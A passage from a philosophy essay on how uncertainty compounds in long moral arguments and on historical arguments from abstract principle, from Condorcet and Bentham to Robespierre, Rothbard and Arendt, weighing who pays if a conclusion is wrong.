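Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which gives almost no weight to the most extreme outcomes at either end of a gamble, however we describe them. But it still needs a threshold, and tiny differences in probability near it matter too much. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives would be no better than a chance of creating one if the first were just below the threshold and the second just above it. A lower threshold would permit more long shots, while a higher one would require us to ignore risks that sensible people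 insure against.

### Leaving some options unranked

The remaining proposal is to give up universal domain. McLaughlin (2022), in *Getting on a different train*, recommends this to effective altruists, whose movement tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of them call utilitarianism's increasingly strange conclusions the "train to crazy town" and ask where a reasonable person should get off. McLaughlin replies that there may be nowhere to get off, because the later conclusions require no additional premises.

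On McLaughlin's view, values such as welfare, justice and loyalty matter in different ways and cannot all be measured on a common scale. Some comparisons are still easy, and utilitarian calculation is often useful, for example in choosing between charities that do similar work. But as we add welfare to the worse of two options, we may reach a point where neither is better, but they are not equally good. We then have to judge the particular case without a formula. McLaughlin was a little over 60% confident that something like this was right.

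In 1996 Cowen called this move "a surrender, not a solution". He argued that the Repugnant Conclusion disturbs us because we thought we could compare the two populations. He seems to have changed his mind. McLaughlin quotes a later interview with the philosopher William MacAskill in which Cowen said that universal domain "doesn't really work anywhere". MacAskill answered that moral reasoning should be more ambitious.

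Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, treats the devil's tickets similarly. He regards decision theory as a tool that people managed without for most of history, and thinks they can stop using it when it gives bad results. That seems sensible for a tool, though someone still has to decide which results are bad.

McLaughlin accepts that no principle determines where calculation should stop but argues, following Bernard Williams, that there can be good reason to draw a line somewhere without a reason to draw it in one particular place. This is true of speed limits, and it may be true here. Two careful people could then draw the line in different places, and neither could show that the other was mistaken.

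The proposal also gives up the judgement, shared by most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion, that the smaller, happier population is *better*. If the two populations are incomparable, we can say only that the smaller one is not worse. A donor facing Dyson's Wager still has to send the $2,000 somewhere, and if neither option is better, the ranking does not count against sending it to the positronium laboratory and letting someone die of malaria. To say that the donor should have bought the bednets, we would need a judgement about the case that the theory does not supply.

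## How errors add up in long moral arguments

Wilkinson's case for funding the positronium laboratory has several premises, and a donor could find each one convincing without believing they are all true. Most arguments for extreme conclusions are like this, and each extra premise is another chance for the argument to go wrong.

### Ten premises at 95%

Suppose a valid argument has ten premises and you are 95% sure of each. The probability that all ten are true depends on how much the cases in which they are false overlap. It is highest, at 95%, if the premises are all false in the same cases, and lowest, at 50%, if no two are ever false together. If the premises are independent, so that learning about some gives you no information about the others, the probability is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

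| Premises, each 95% likely | All true, at worst | All true, if independent | All true, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 86% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. In the worst case, ten premises that are each 5% uncertain make the conclusion 50% uncertain. This limit is higher than necessary if the argument can do without some of its premises. For example, if the conclusion requires only that at least one of two charities works, and you have a 10% doubt about each, these doubts together add at most 10% to the conclusion's uncertainty, rather than 20%.

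Moral premises are rarely independent. If Singer is wrong that distance makes no difference to our duties, he is more likely to be wrong that the presence of other people who could help makes no difference. Because such doubts overlap, the probability that all the premises are true is higher than the figure calculated for independent premises.

The number of premises also depends on how the argument is written. Singer's claim that giving prevents deaths without a comparable sacrifice takes up one line, but it contains several premises: that the charity is honest, that the aid works and that the giver loses nothing of comparable importance. The opposing view, that people in rich countries have no such duty, also has unstated premises. The arithmetic is a reason to be less confident in long arguments, but not a reason to favour what people already believed.

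### If the argument is flawed

A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a standard formula to take account of this. Let X be the claim in question and A the claim that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, which is 1 when X is the conclusion of a deductive argument. If the argument has a 60% chance of being sound, and a reader would give its conclusion a 5% chance if it were not, that reader should give the conclusion a probability of 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 62%. A reader who would give the conclusion a 50% chance if the argument were unsound should give it 80%. The two readers can agree about every premise and still disagree about how likely the conclusion is.

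Ord and his colleagues were writing about catastrophes, including the fear that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider might threaten humanity. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reasoning looks solid, so we give it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, we give the catastrophe a one in a thousand chance of happening. The formula gives a total of just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

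An error rate of one in a thousand may be too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on getting them right. Moral philosophy has no such statistics, partly because philosophers disagree about which arguments contain mistakes.

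A second argument for the same conclusion can make it more reliable. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. But arguments for the same moral conclusion often share a premise, such as that everyone's welfare counts equally, and a mistake in that premise can defeat them all.

### From agony to a hangnail

Some arguments repeat the same kind of step many times. *Hedonic Value* (Rachels, 1998) describes nine headaches. The first is five minutes of agonising migraine, and the last is a day of pain only slightly worse than being unconscious. Each headache is somewhat milder than the one before but lasts about twice as long, so it seems worse. Yet most of the migraine sufferers Rachels spoke to would choose the day of mild pain over the five minutes of agony.

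A longer chain starts with one year of excruciating agony, then moves to a hundred years of slightly less intense pain, then ten thousand years of slightly milder pain still, and so on for 25 steps, ending with 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Temkin's version goes from two years of torture to an annoying hangnail lasting thousands of years.

Rachels and Temkin conclude that "better than" is not transitive, as Temkin had already argued about populations. Rachels thinks differences in the intensity of pain matter far more once they are large enough. Each step in the chain involves only a small difference, so someone who checks one step at a time never compares torture with a hangnail.

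Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve objected that the reductions in pain might get smaller and smaller, so that the chain never reached mild pain. They compared this to Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles never catches the tortoise. In *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, Carlson replied that we can make every reduction the same size, and that people can probably distinguish only a finite number of pain levels.

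A better objection is that some of the steps are mistaken. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample*, suggests that people use a shortcut based on similarity. Two neighbouring pains are almost equally intense, so people ignore the difference in intensity and compare only how long the pains last. This may do little harm in one comparison, but someone who does it 25 times ends up ignoring the whole difference between agony and mild discomfort. The errors add up because they all favour the shorter pain. Even without a shared bias, 25 independent judgements, each 95% likely to be right, have only a 28% chance of all being right.

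Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, argues against the chains without assuming transitivity. His version, in which the pain lasts twice as long at each step, goes like this:

1. Add three years of ecstasy to every item. Suppose this is just enough to make the first, with its year of agony, neither good nor bad overall.
2. The fourth item has eight years of pain almost as intense, so it is bad overall.
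3. Each item is worse than the one before, and anything worse than something bad is also bad. So the last item, which combines the ecstasy with a very long mild discomfort, is bad.
4. The first item seems worse than the last, so it must be bad too. But we chose it to be neutral.

Nebel concludes that either one of the steps or the comparison between the two ends must be wrong. He suspects that the chains resemble the ancient puzzle about the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Rachels had denied the resemblance, arguing that losing one hair doesn't change whether a man is bald, whereas every step in his chains changes how bad the pain is. Nebel grants that the cases differ, but thinks they share a source of error. A slight change in intensity never seems enough to outweigh a large change in duration, although many slight changes together may be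 enough.

The mistake could also be in the comparison between the two ends. Rachels considers an argument that the mild pain is worse. If a million years of it are worse than three seconds of agony, and the badness of pain adds up over time, then 10¹⁶ years of it are worse than a year of agony. He gets this figure by counting ten billion three-second periods in a year, but there are only about ten million. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, since the correct figure of about 10¹³ years is also far less than 10⁵⁰. Rachels rejects the argument because he doubts the premise about the three seconds.

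### Principles in extreme cases

Two principles can give the same answer in nearly every case people have met and completely different answers in extreme ones. In Cowen's dilemma, for example, the two rules for scoring welfare give one unit almost the same score, 1 point and 0.99, and the scores differ widely only as the amounts grow. Someone who had compared only small amounts could not tell which rule their judgements fit.

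Two moral principles can agree in ordinary cases and conflict in unusual ones. "Make people happy" and "give people what they want" both imply that a doctor should set a broken leg and that a neighbour should return a borrowed ladder. They conflict over whether to give everyone a drug that would keep them blissful against their will. Someone might be 95% sure of the first principle because it has worked in thousands of ordinary cases. But those cases support the second about equally well, so they give little reason to be 95% sure of either in the case of the drug.

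Ord and colleagues mention a similar fault in computing. A widely used search routine in Java contained an error that nobody found for nine years, because it appeared only in searches of very large lists.

Philosophers still need extreme cases, because the two principles agree about ordinary ones. But people have no practice judging extreme cases, and if they learned what "good" means from ordinary cases, the word may not have a settled meaning in extreme ones.

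### Which arguments people hear about

Arguments that become famous tend to have surprising conclusions, because few people repeat an argument that we should usually keep our promises. This makes famous arguments more likely to be flawed than arguments in general.

Suppose a thousand arguments look sound, but 50 contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Suppose also that 2% of the 950 sound arguments reach a startling conclusion, compared with 40% of the flawed ones, because a mistake can produce almost any conclusion. That makes 19 sound arguments with startling conclusions and 20 flawed ones. Someone who hears only about these 39 should think each is about as likely to be flawed as sound, even though 95% of the original thousand were sound.

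These numbers are invented, and they assume that common opinion is mostly right. Where common opinion is badly wrong, sound arguments will often have startling conclusions too. Famous arguments also get more scrutiny. Philosophers have been looking for mistakes in Singer's argument for more than fifty years, so they would probably have found a simple blunder by now. A false premise that seems true to almost everyone could go unnoticed for much longer.

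### Rewarding good arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether selecting the best arguments leads to better verdicts. Working at Google DeepMind, they had a small language model write competing arguments about 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. The model then compared the arguments in pairs, and the researchers trained it to produce more of the kind it preferred. Among pairs that people had also rated, the model's stable preferences matched theirs almost four times in five.

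Before training, the model changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas when the options appeared in reverse order, and after training it did so on 6.6%. But its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's framing of a problem slightly more often. It also used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often.

The experiment covers only one small model, and the fable test counts only one moral per fable as correct. It is still relevant to Wei Dai's worry about the order in which people hear moral arguments, because the model became less sensitive to order without getting better at finding the right answer.

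### Declining to believe an argument

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that it is sometimes reasonable to refuse to believe an argument even when you can't find anything wrong with it. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed catastrophes in the solar system, and thought he was obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right too, and so did the replies to them. He stopped switching sides after reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he was a poor judge of arguments about ancient history and should leave the subject to archaeologists.

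Probability theory supports part of this. Suppose you give a claim a 2% chance of being true. If a clever advocate could argue for it equally well whether or not it was true, a convincing argument should leave your estimate at 2%. If true claims were three times as likely as false ones to have such an argument, your estimate should rise to about 6%. Alexander says he would not admit "even the slightest possibility" that the argument was right, which these calculations don't justify, since neither lowers the estimate below 2%.

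Unlike Moore, who relied on being sure that he had a hand, Alexander only needs to doubt his own ability to judge the argument. He trusts his own reasoning in most matters and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

In *Book Review* (2022), on MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Alexander compares a moral philosopher to a mugger who proves that you must either hand over your wallet or accept something absurd. Faced with the argument that leads from a happy population to the Repugnant Conclusion, he says he would keep the happy population. If someone offered him a series of 28 changes, each obviously better than the last, that ended with seagulls pecking out his eyes, he would refuse the first. He admits that this is "anti-intellectual". It may also be overcautious, since someone who can refuse an apparent improvement could accept the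 first few changes and then stop.

One could object that this policy would protect any prejudice. A slave-owner in 1750 who could not answer the Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay might have decided that clever people can prove anything, and kept his slaves. Alexander concedes much of this. He notes that which beliefs sound weird depends on where you grew up, and that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird. He also thinks that people who follow arguments are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

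Following arguments can also lead to terrible things. A law student who commented on the essay had been studying the history of eugenics and found the arguments for compulsory sterilisation very convincing. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law by eight votes to one, and the dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons.

Butler and the slave-owner might both have felt that an argument must be wrong somewhere, so we can't tell from that feeling alone which of them to imitate. When Alexander gave up on Velikovsky, he could rely on archaeologists, who had evidence about the ancient world that he lacked. Someone who declines to accept a moral argument has no comparable group of experts who agree, and usually goes back to the beliefs they grew up with. If those beliefs are badly wrong, as the slave-owner's were, declining the argument leaves them uncorrected.

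## Abstract principles in politics since the eighteenth century

Since the eighteenth century, political writers have drawn many startling conclusions from general principles about liberty, equality and happiness. Most people now accept some of these conclusions so completely that they no longer notice an argument behind them. Others still repel nearly everyone, and governments have used a few of them to justify killing people.

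### Condorcet against slavery

In *Reflections on Negro Slavery* (1781), the French mathematician and reformer Condorcet argued that slavery is a crime worse than theft, because a thief takes some of a person's property, while a slave-owner takes all of it, along with the slave's ability to acquire more, control over his time and strength, and the right to dispose of his own person. Condorcet concluded that a state that frees slaves owes their owners nothing, just as it owes nothing to a thief when a court makes him return stolen goods. Even if the law had tolerated the crime for so long that nobody could now punish it, he argued, no one had a right to profit from it.

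Condorcet published the book under the name of an invented Swiss pastor because he thought a foreigner's work would be harder to dismiss. He complained that opponents of reform in France thought they had won an argument once they had attributed a proposal to the *philosophes*, the reforming writers of the Enlightenment. He replied that the *philosophes* were also responsible for inoculation against smallpox and for ending the practice of crushing suspects' bones to make them confess.

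Pitts and Suarez (2026), in *Cugoano, Condorcet, and Abolition on the Eve of Revolution*, report that Condorcet thought only the immediate abolition of slavery would fully satisfy justice, but proposed a gradual plan. He did so partly because he believed slavery had brutalised its victims so badly that they could not yet exercise their rights safely. Until they could, they would remain under the control of planters he considered criminals. Condorcet is famous for a paradox about voting, and Gano (2016), in *L'impensé d'un humanisme, l'autre paradoxe de Condorcet*, calls this combination of views his other paradox.

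Quobna Ottobah Cugoano, who had been a slave in Grenada, demanded in 1787 that Britain free all slaves "without any hesitation, or delay for a moment". In Saint-Domingue, France's largest Caribbean colony, Africans died on average within eight years of arriving, so a slow emancipation would have come too late for most of them. Cugoano's view has lasted better than Condorcet's compromise. Pitts and Suarez think it highly probable that Condorcet arranged the French translation of Cugoano's book, which would mean he wanted people to read a more radical view than he would sign himself.

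The argument alone did not free anyone. Planters persuaded most of the revolutionary legislators that abolition was impractical because the colonies were too valuable. France abolished slavery in 1794, after a slave revolt in Saint-Domingue forced it to act, but Napoleon restored slavery in 1802 and it lasted until 1848.

### Condorcet on women's citizenship

In July 1790, when the Revolution had declared that all men had equal rights, Condorcet published an essay translated as *The first essay on the political rights of women*. Its argument is short:

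1. People have rights simply because they are sentient beings who can acquire moral ideas and reason about them.
2. Women are such beings.
3. So women have the same rights as men.
4. Excluding people from a right they have is tyranny, unless they are incapable of exercising it.
5. Women are capable of exercising the rights of citizens.
6. So excluding women from citizenship is tyranny.

Condorcet's readers had already accepted something like the first premise. They invoked equal rights for three or four hundred men but forgot them for twelve million women, and he thought only habit could explain this.

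Most of Condorcet's essay defends the premise about women's capability. He argued that pregnancy was no reason to deny women the vote, since nobody proposed taking it from men with gout. Even if no woman had shown genius, that could not justify excluding women, because most voters had shown none either. To the claim that women followed their feelings and lacked a sense of justice, he answered that the law had kept them out of every activity in which people acquire one. It was unjust to deny women a right because they lacked the experience that exercising it would give them. The same reasoning would exclude labourers who had no time to study, and eventually everyone without a legal education.

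This is a good answer, and it also applies to Condorcet's plan for the slaves. He had proposed delaying their rights because of defects that slavery itself had caused. Slavery may do worse damage than exclusion from politics, but he needed to show that more time under the planters would repair it.

He also discussed whether women's votes would harm society, but denied that such harm could justify an injustice. Tyrants, he wrote, had appealed to expediency to defend the slave trade, censorship and torture. He answered the fear that women would abandon their homes by arguing that politics would no more take them from their children than it took farm workers from their ploughs.

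New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and French women first voted in 1945. Condorcet's conclusion that women should have the vote is now so ordinary that it hardly seems to need his premises, but a reader in 1790 could have avoided it by rejecting the first premise. Condorcet acknowledged this when he wrote that either no human being has any true rights or all have the same.

### Bentham on sex between men

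In eighteenth-century England the penalty for sex between men was hanging. About 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote more than sixty manuscript pages, now published as *Offences Against One's Self*, on whether there was any good reason to punish it. As a utilitarian, he thought the law should punish an act only to prevent some harm. He found that the act caused no pain when both partners were willing (if one was not, he classed it as a kind of rape) and no public alarm, since nobody had to take part. The remaining danger was that others would follow the example, but that is a harm only if the act itself is harmful.

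Bentham then considered the usual reasons for punishment. Montesquieu thought the practice weakened men. Bentham replied that it had been common among the Greeks and Romans, who were reputed to be tougher and braver than any modern nation. Voltaire thought it would destroy the human race if it became general. Bentham answered that population depends mainly on the food supply, and that men would have to lose nearly all their interest in women before births fell. He added that if concern for population justified burning these men, monks "ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire", since celibacy really would end the human race if everyone practised it.

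He gave more weight to the objection that women might lose husbands. He wrote that women's interests deserved exactly as much of a legislator's attention as men's. But men also married to have children, connect families and enjoy lasting companionship, so he expected few women to lose by it.

Bentham called the acts he was defending "abominations" and the desire for them "preposterous". Some of this may have been caution, but his argument lets people keep their disgust as long as they also show a harm. The argument has a gap, because much of his ancient evidence concerns boys and he never explains who is old enough to be a willing partner. Modern laws that permit the acts he defended also set an age of consent.

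Bentham did not publish these pages. Sverdlik (2024), in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c. 1780*, notes that his published book on morals and legislation never mentions sodomy, though several passages suggest that it does no harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The History of Feminism*, Condorcet also held that sodomy was not a crime, on the grounds that it violated nobody's rights. England last hanged men for sodomy in 1835, and sex between men in private remained illegal there until 1967.

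### Godwin's fire

William Godwin also judged conduct by the general good, but he reached conclusions that few people have accepted. In *Political Justice*, first published in 1793, he imagined a fire in the palace of Archbishop Fénelon, when a rescuer can save either the archbishop or his valet:

1. I ought to save the life that will contribute more to the general good.
2. Fénelon is about to write *Telemachus*, a book that will make thousands of readers better and happier.
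3. The valet will do nothing comparable.
4. So I ought to save Fénelon.

The argument is the same whoever the valet is. If I am the valet, I should choose to die. If he is my father, I should leave him in the fire, because there is no "magic" in the word "my" that could overturn an impartial truth. Another version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin*, replaces the valet with a chambermaid who is my mother.

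Godwin considered the objection that I owe my father something for bringing me up. He replied that kindness deserves the same esteem whoever receives it, so a stranger has as much reason to value my father as I do. He concluded that gratitude, if it means preferring people because they helped *me*, is no part of justice or virtue. To the objection that people do more good overall when they return each other's kindnesses, Godwin answered that this would mean treating a man as if he had ten times his real worth.

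That reply is beside the point, because a son can save his father without thinking him more valuable than Fénelon. He may think that his father has a special claim on him, or that society is better when parents can rely on their children's help. Godwin partly accepted the second idea, since he allowed that people should ordinarily provide for their own families first while society had no better arrangement.

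Godwin said that his examples showed justice to be "a principle of deduction" for every moral question, and that mistakes in particular examples would not invalidate the general conclusion. But if the principle entails that I should leave my father in the fire, and I should not, then the principle is false. Godwin could defend the principle by disputing the assumed facts about Fénelon's book, but most people who reject the conclusion would still reject it if they accepted those facts.

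Godwin also opposed promises, using the argument that Pigden later used against Searle. The *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* calls them "absolutely considered, an evil". On this view, if I promise money to a good cause and a better one appears before I pay, I should give to the better one. But the first charity may already have hired staff, and if everyone reasoned as Godwin did, no charity could plan ahead. He conceded that people could not avoid some kinds of promise.

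According to an online edition of *An Enquiry concerning Political Justice*, in 1798 Godwin toned down some of his political claims and added chapters on sympathy. A year later, in the preface to a novel, he wrote that private affections were part of human nature and compatible with justice.

### Robespierre on virtue and terror

On 5 February 1794 Maximilien Robespierre, the most prominent member of the committee that governed revolutionary France, gave a speech on the principles of political morality. He began with Montesquieu's idea that a republic depends on virtue, by which he meant love of one's country and its laws. Because France was at war and had enemies at home, he argued that its revolutionary government needed both virtue and terror, since terror without virtue is deadly and virtue without terror is powerless. He said terror was only "prompt, severe, inflexible justice" and therefore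 came from virtue. He called it a consequence of the general principle of democracy, applied to the country's most urgent needs.

The argument depends on this definition of terror as prompt, severe and inflexible justice. But a court can be all three without finding out whether the accused is guilty, which justice requires. In June 1794 a new law denied defence lawyers to people tried by the Revolutionary Tribunal and made death the only penalty. Over the next seven weeks, the tribunal in Paris condemned more than 1,300 people. Robespierre died on the guillotine in July. Condorcet, who had gone into hiding after attacking the new constitution, had died in a prison cell in March.

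These events cannot be blamed simply on abstract principle. The general principle of democracy did not require anyone to abolish defence lawyers, and Robespierre had also argued from principle in 1791, when he asked the National Assembly to abolish the death penalty. One of his reasons was that judges make mistakes and an execution cannot be undone. He later changed his conclusion mostly on the basis of a claim about an emergency, the kind of appeal to expediency that Condorcet had warned against.

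### Rothbard on feeding a child

Nobody has governed a country on Murray Rothbard's principles, but he drew an equally repellent conclusion from them. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) he argued roughly as follows:

1. Each person owns himself or herself.
2. The law may use force only against people who invade someone else's person or property.
3. A parent who does not feed a child invades neither.
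4. So the law may not force parents to feed their children.

Rothbard accepted that a parent "should have the legal right *not* to feed the child", even if the child died. He did not say this would be morally right, and he held that parents may not kill or injure their children. He also thought such neglect would be rare if parents could freely transfer their parental rights to people who wanted the children.

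Rothbard's second premise seems attractive when the law would otherwise force a stranger to work for someone else, but much less so when applied to a parent and a baby. Parents have created someone who cannot survive without help, and they may be keeping the baby in a house where nobody else can help. A libertarian could accept that those facts create an enforceable duty, but would then have to revise the premise. Rothbard kept it, which may be why he was so pleased with Hoppe's attempt to prove libertarian rights.

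### Burke and Shigalyov

The Irish-born politician Edmund Burke attacked this way of reasoning in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), more than three years before Robespierre's speech. He argued that circumstances determine whether a political principle does good or harm. Liberty is good in the abstract, he wrote, but nobody would congratulate a murderer who had escaped from prison on recovering his natural rights. He believed that each person has only a small stock of reason, whereas old institutions contain the experience of many generations. Burke predicted that France would fall under the control of a popular general, as it did when Napoleon took power in 1799.

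He also wrote that the more the rights claimed by the theorists were "metaphysically true", the more they were "morally and politically false". This cannot be literally true, because a true claim about what people ought to do does not become false in politics. But a true principle may be only one of the premises needed to decide what to do, and that is a fair criticism of someone who goes straight from "liberty is good" to a new constitution.

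Burke himself relied on general principles when he needed them. When he prosecuted Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, for misrule, he condemned "geographical morality", his term for the idea that conduct wrong in Europe could be acceptable in Asia.

The Russian novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky made a related criticism through satire. In *Demons* (1871–72), a theorist called Shigalyov tells a meeting of revolutionaries that he has become entangled in his own data, having started from unlimited freedom and arrived at unlimited despotism. Under his system, one tenth of humanity would have absolute power over the other nine tenths, who would become a sort of herd. He admits that this contradicts his original idea, but insists that no other solution is possible.

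If Shigalyov's reasoning is valid, he has derived a contradiction, so at least one of his premises is false. A mathematician with this result would look for the mistake, but Shigalyov treats the despotism he has derived as a discovery. The scene is funny because he reasons carefully and then ignores what the contradiction implies, so it is a better argument against misusing logic than against logic itself.

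### Oakeshott's cookery book

Burke thought reformers had too little experience, and the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott argued that experience contains a kind of knowledge they could never get from principles. In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), he distinguished technical knowledge, which people can write down as rules, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A cookery book contains the technique of cooking, but not everything a good cook knows. A pupil learns the rest by working alongside one.

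Oakeshott's "Rationalist" believes that only technical knowledge counts as knowledge. He thinks every political problem has one correct solution, which every place should adopt. He trusts an ideology because it seems complete in itself, as the rules of a game do. Oakeshott replied that nobody can teach even a game to an empty mind, since the learner must already know what it is to follow a rule. Oakeshott's example of an "intrepid Rationalist" was Godwin, who thought that all sufficiently enlightened people would approve of the same best form of government.

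Michael Oakeshott thought political principles were "abridgments" of existing habits and traditions, according to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People who forget this treat a summary of their own customs as a universal truth. The criticism applies well to Rothbard, whose rule against invading property summarises how strangers ought to treat each other and leaves out how families live.

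But the encyclopedia also notes that experience and judgement are fallible. A bad cook finds out when people leave their food. A planter could learn from his father to run a plantation with great skill, but he would not learn from this that he had no right to own the people working there. They knew it, but he did not have to listen to them.

Oakeshott's examples show that his objection applies equally to good and bad reforms. His list of the products of Rationalism includes the Declaration of the Rights of Man, the revival of Gaelic as an official language and "Votes for Women". British women had been voting for nearly thirty years when he wrote this in 1947. He might have been right that a general principle inspired women's suffrage, but that would count in favour of such principles.

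### Arendt on deduction from one idea

Hannah Arendt, a German-born political thinker who had fled the Nazis, attacked the use of deduction in politics in *Ideology and Terror*, which became a chapter of her book *The Origins of Totalitarianism*. She defined an ideology as "the logic of an idea", which explains the whole of history by deducing everything from one premise, such as the struggle between races or between classes. She argued that once people accept the premise, they can learn nothing from experience, because they already have an explanation for every event.

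Arendt thought that Hitler and Stalin added nothing to these ideas except consistency. Hitler was proud of his "ice cold reasoning", and Stalin praised the "irresistible force of logic" in Lenin's speeches. Both argued that whoever says A must also say B and C. By this reasoning, the members of a "dying" class had to die, and the state had to exterminate a race that was "unfit to live". They regarded anyone who accepted the premise but shrank from the conclusion as stupid or a coward.

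The premises were false. History does not obey a law that one party can read, and nobody's right to live depends on race. The inferences were also invalid. In one sense, a class dies when people stop earning their living in a certain way. The hand-loom weavers of England disappeared as a class without anyone having to kill them. The argument from "this class is dying" to "these people must die" uses "die" in two different senses. It also moves from a prediction to a duty, which requires a further moral premise. A racist who believed that some people had no right to live would likewise need another premise to conclude that he ought to kill them.

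Arendt also reconstructed the argument that Soviet interrogators used to extract false confessions:

1. You agree that history is a struggle between classes and that the Party leads it.
2. So the Party is always right.
3. At this stage of history certain crimes must occur, and the Party must punish them.
4. So either you committed them or the Party needs you to play the criminal.
5. If you refuse to confess, you obstruct history and become a real enemy.

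She thought this worked because people are afraid of contradicting themselves. But the second statement does not follow from the first, since a leader can make mistakes. The prisoner also knows that the Party is wrong about something, because it says he is a spy and he knows he is not. Someone who wanted above all to avoid contradiction would stop believing in the Party's infallibility. Interrogators also used beatings, sleeplessness and threats against families, which suggests that they did not rely on logic alone.

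Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did not follow their premises very strictly either. They signed a pact in August 1939, although each regarded the other's creed as an enemy. Arendt says that ideologists can explain such contradictions as stages in a single movement of history. That may be true, but a theory that can explain anything does not force its followers to do one thing rather than another, so their leaders decide what to do and then describe the decision as a deduction.

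Her point about experience is stronger. The people she describes would draw conclusions from their premises, but they could no longer treat a terrible conclusion as evidence against a premise.

### Attacks on principle by defenders of slavery

The American defenders of slavery are strong evidence that people who distrusted abstract reasoning do not have a better record than those who relied on it, which suggests that such reasoning is not the main danger. In 1848 John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, attacked the statement that all men are born free and equal, saying that "there is not a word of truth in it". He argued that only infants are born, not men, and that infants are not free. He thought that liberty was a reward for peoples who had become fit for it, and that the belief in equality was one of the most dangerous errors in politics.

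George Fitzhugh, a Virginian lawyer, used history in the same way. *Sociology for the South* (1854) argued that most societies had kept slaves, and that the free labour of England and the northern states was a recent experiment that had already failed. Much of his evidence was the misery of factory workers, which was real. Burke's respect for old institutions and suspicion of untested theories gave Fitzhugh a ready-made form for his argument. (He was hardly free of theory himself. He wanted southerners to defend slavery as a good system for workers in general, and not merely for black people.)

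Condorcet argued in 1790 that either everyone has equal rights or nobody has true rights. Calhoun and Fitzhugh later avoided his conclusion by rejecting equal rights. Condorcet could show that the men of 1789 were inconsistent, but this could not persuade anyone who was ready to give up the principle of equal rights.

Having the principle also did not ensure that people applied it. In an extract reprinted by Open Book Publishers, a French writer complained that philosophers who fought bravely against other abuses hardly mentioned black slavery except to joke about it. The writer said they condemned massacres from past centuries while half of Europe was committing this crime in their own time.

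### What the examples can show

A list of famous radical arguments from principle cannot show how often such arguments turn out to be right. Suppose a thousand people made such arguments, and we remember twenty that were right and twenty that were disastrous. If no others were right, the success rate was 2%. If another 480 were right but their conclusions became so ordinary that everyone forgot they had once been radical, the rate was 50%. Our list would be the same in both cases. People also forget foolish arguments that nobody acted on, and historians have more reason to write about the Terror than about a harmless pamphlet.

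We also choose the list by our present opinions, counting Condorcet as a success because we agree with him. Someone in Charleston in 1850 might have put him beside Robespierre and used the killings in Saint-Domingue as proof. That doesn't mean the two views are equally good, but later agreement with a view doesn't show that it was true.

Godwin used the same principle to attack hereditary privilege and to conclude that he should leave his father in a fire. Condorcet rightly argued for women's political rights but wrongly proposed delaying the emancipation of slaves. So we cannot tell the good arguments from the bad simply by asking whether their author was a reasonable person or whether he began from an abstract principle.

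Two other questions separate the examples better: who would pay if the conclusion were wrong, and whether people could find out and reverse it.

| Conclusion | Who would pay if it were wrong | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Free the slaves | Planters, and perhaps the colonial economy | Yes, as Napoleon did |
| Let women vote | Anyone whom bad laws harmed | Yes, by changing the law again |
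| Stop hanging men for sex with men | Perhaps some wives and unmarried women | Yes |
| Save Fénelon | The person left in the fire | No |
| Ignore promises | People who relied on them | Partly |
| Execute the Republic's enemies quickly | Innocent people among the accused | No |
| Let parents refuse to feed a child | The child | The law, but not the death |

Most of the conclusions that have lasted stopped some people from using force against others, and left everyone alive and able to object to the results. Women who could vote could also object to how the vote was working. The Terror killed many of the people who might have objected, and the law of June 1794 made it harder for the rest to disprove a charge.

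But neither question is neutral. A planter could say that abolition used force against him by taking his property. Condorcet's reply, that nobody can own a stolen person, is correct, but it assumes the principle in dispute. Rothbard's conclusion removes a legal duty, and is still terrible because it leaves a baby unprotected. So it isn't enough to ask whether a proposal makes someone freer.

We also have to ask both questions about leaving things as they are. Delaying abolition in 1790 was irreversible for an African who had just landed in Saint-Domingue with about eight years to live, even though a cautious legislator could have said that abolition was an untested theory and that delay could always be reversed later. Similarly, a later change in opinion could not help the men England hanged while Bentham's pages went unread.

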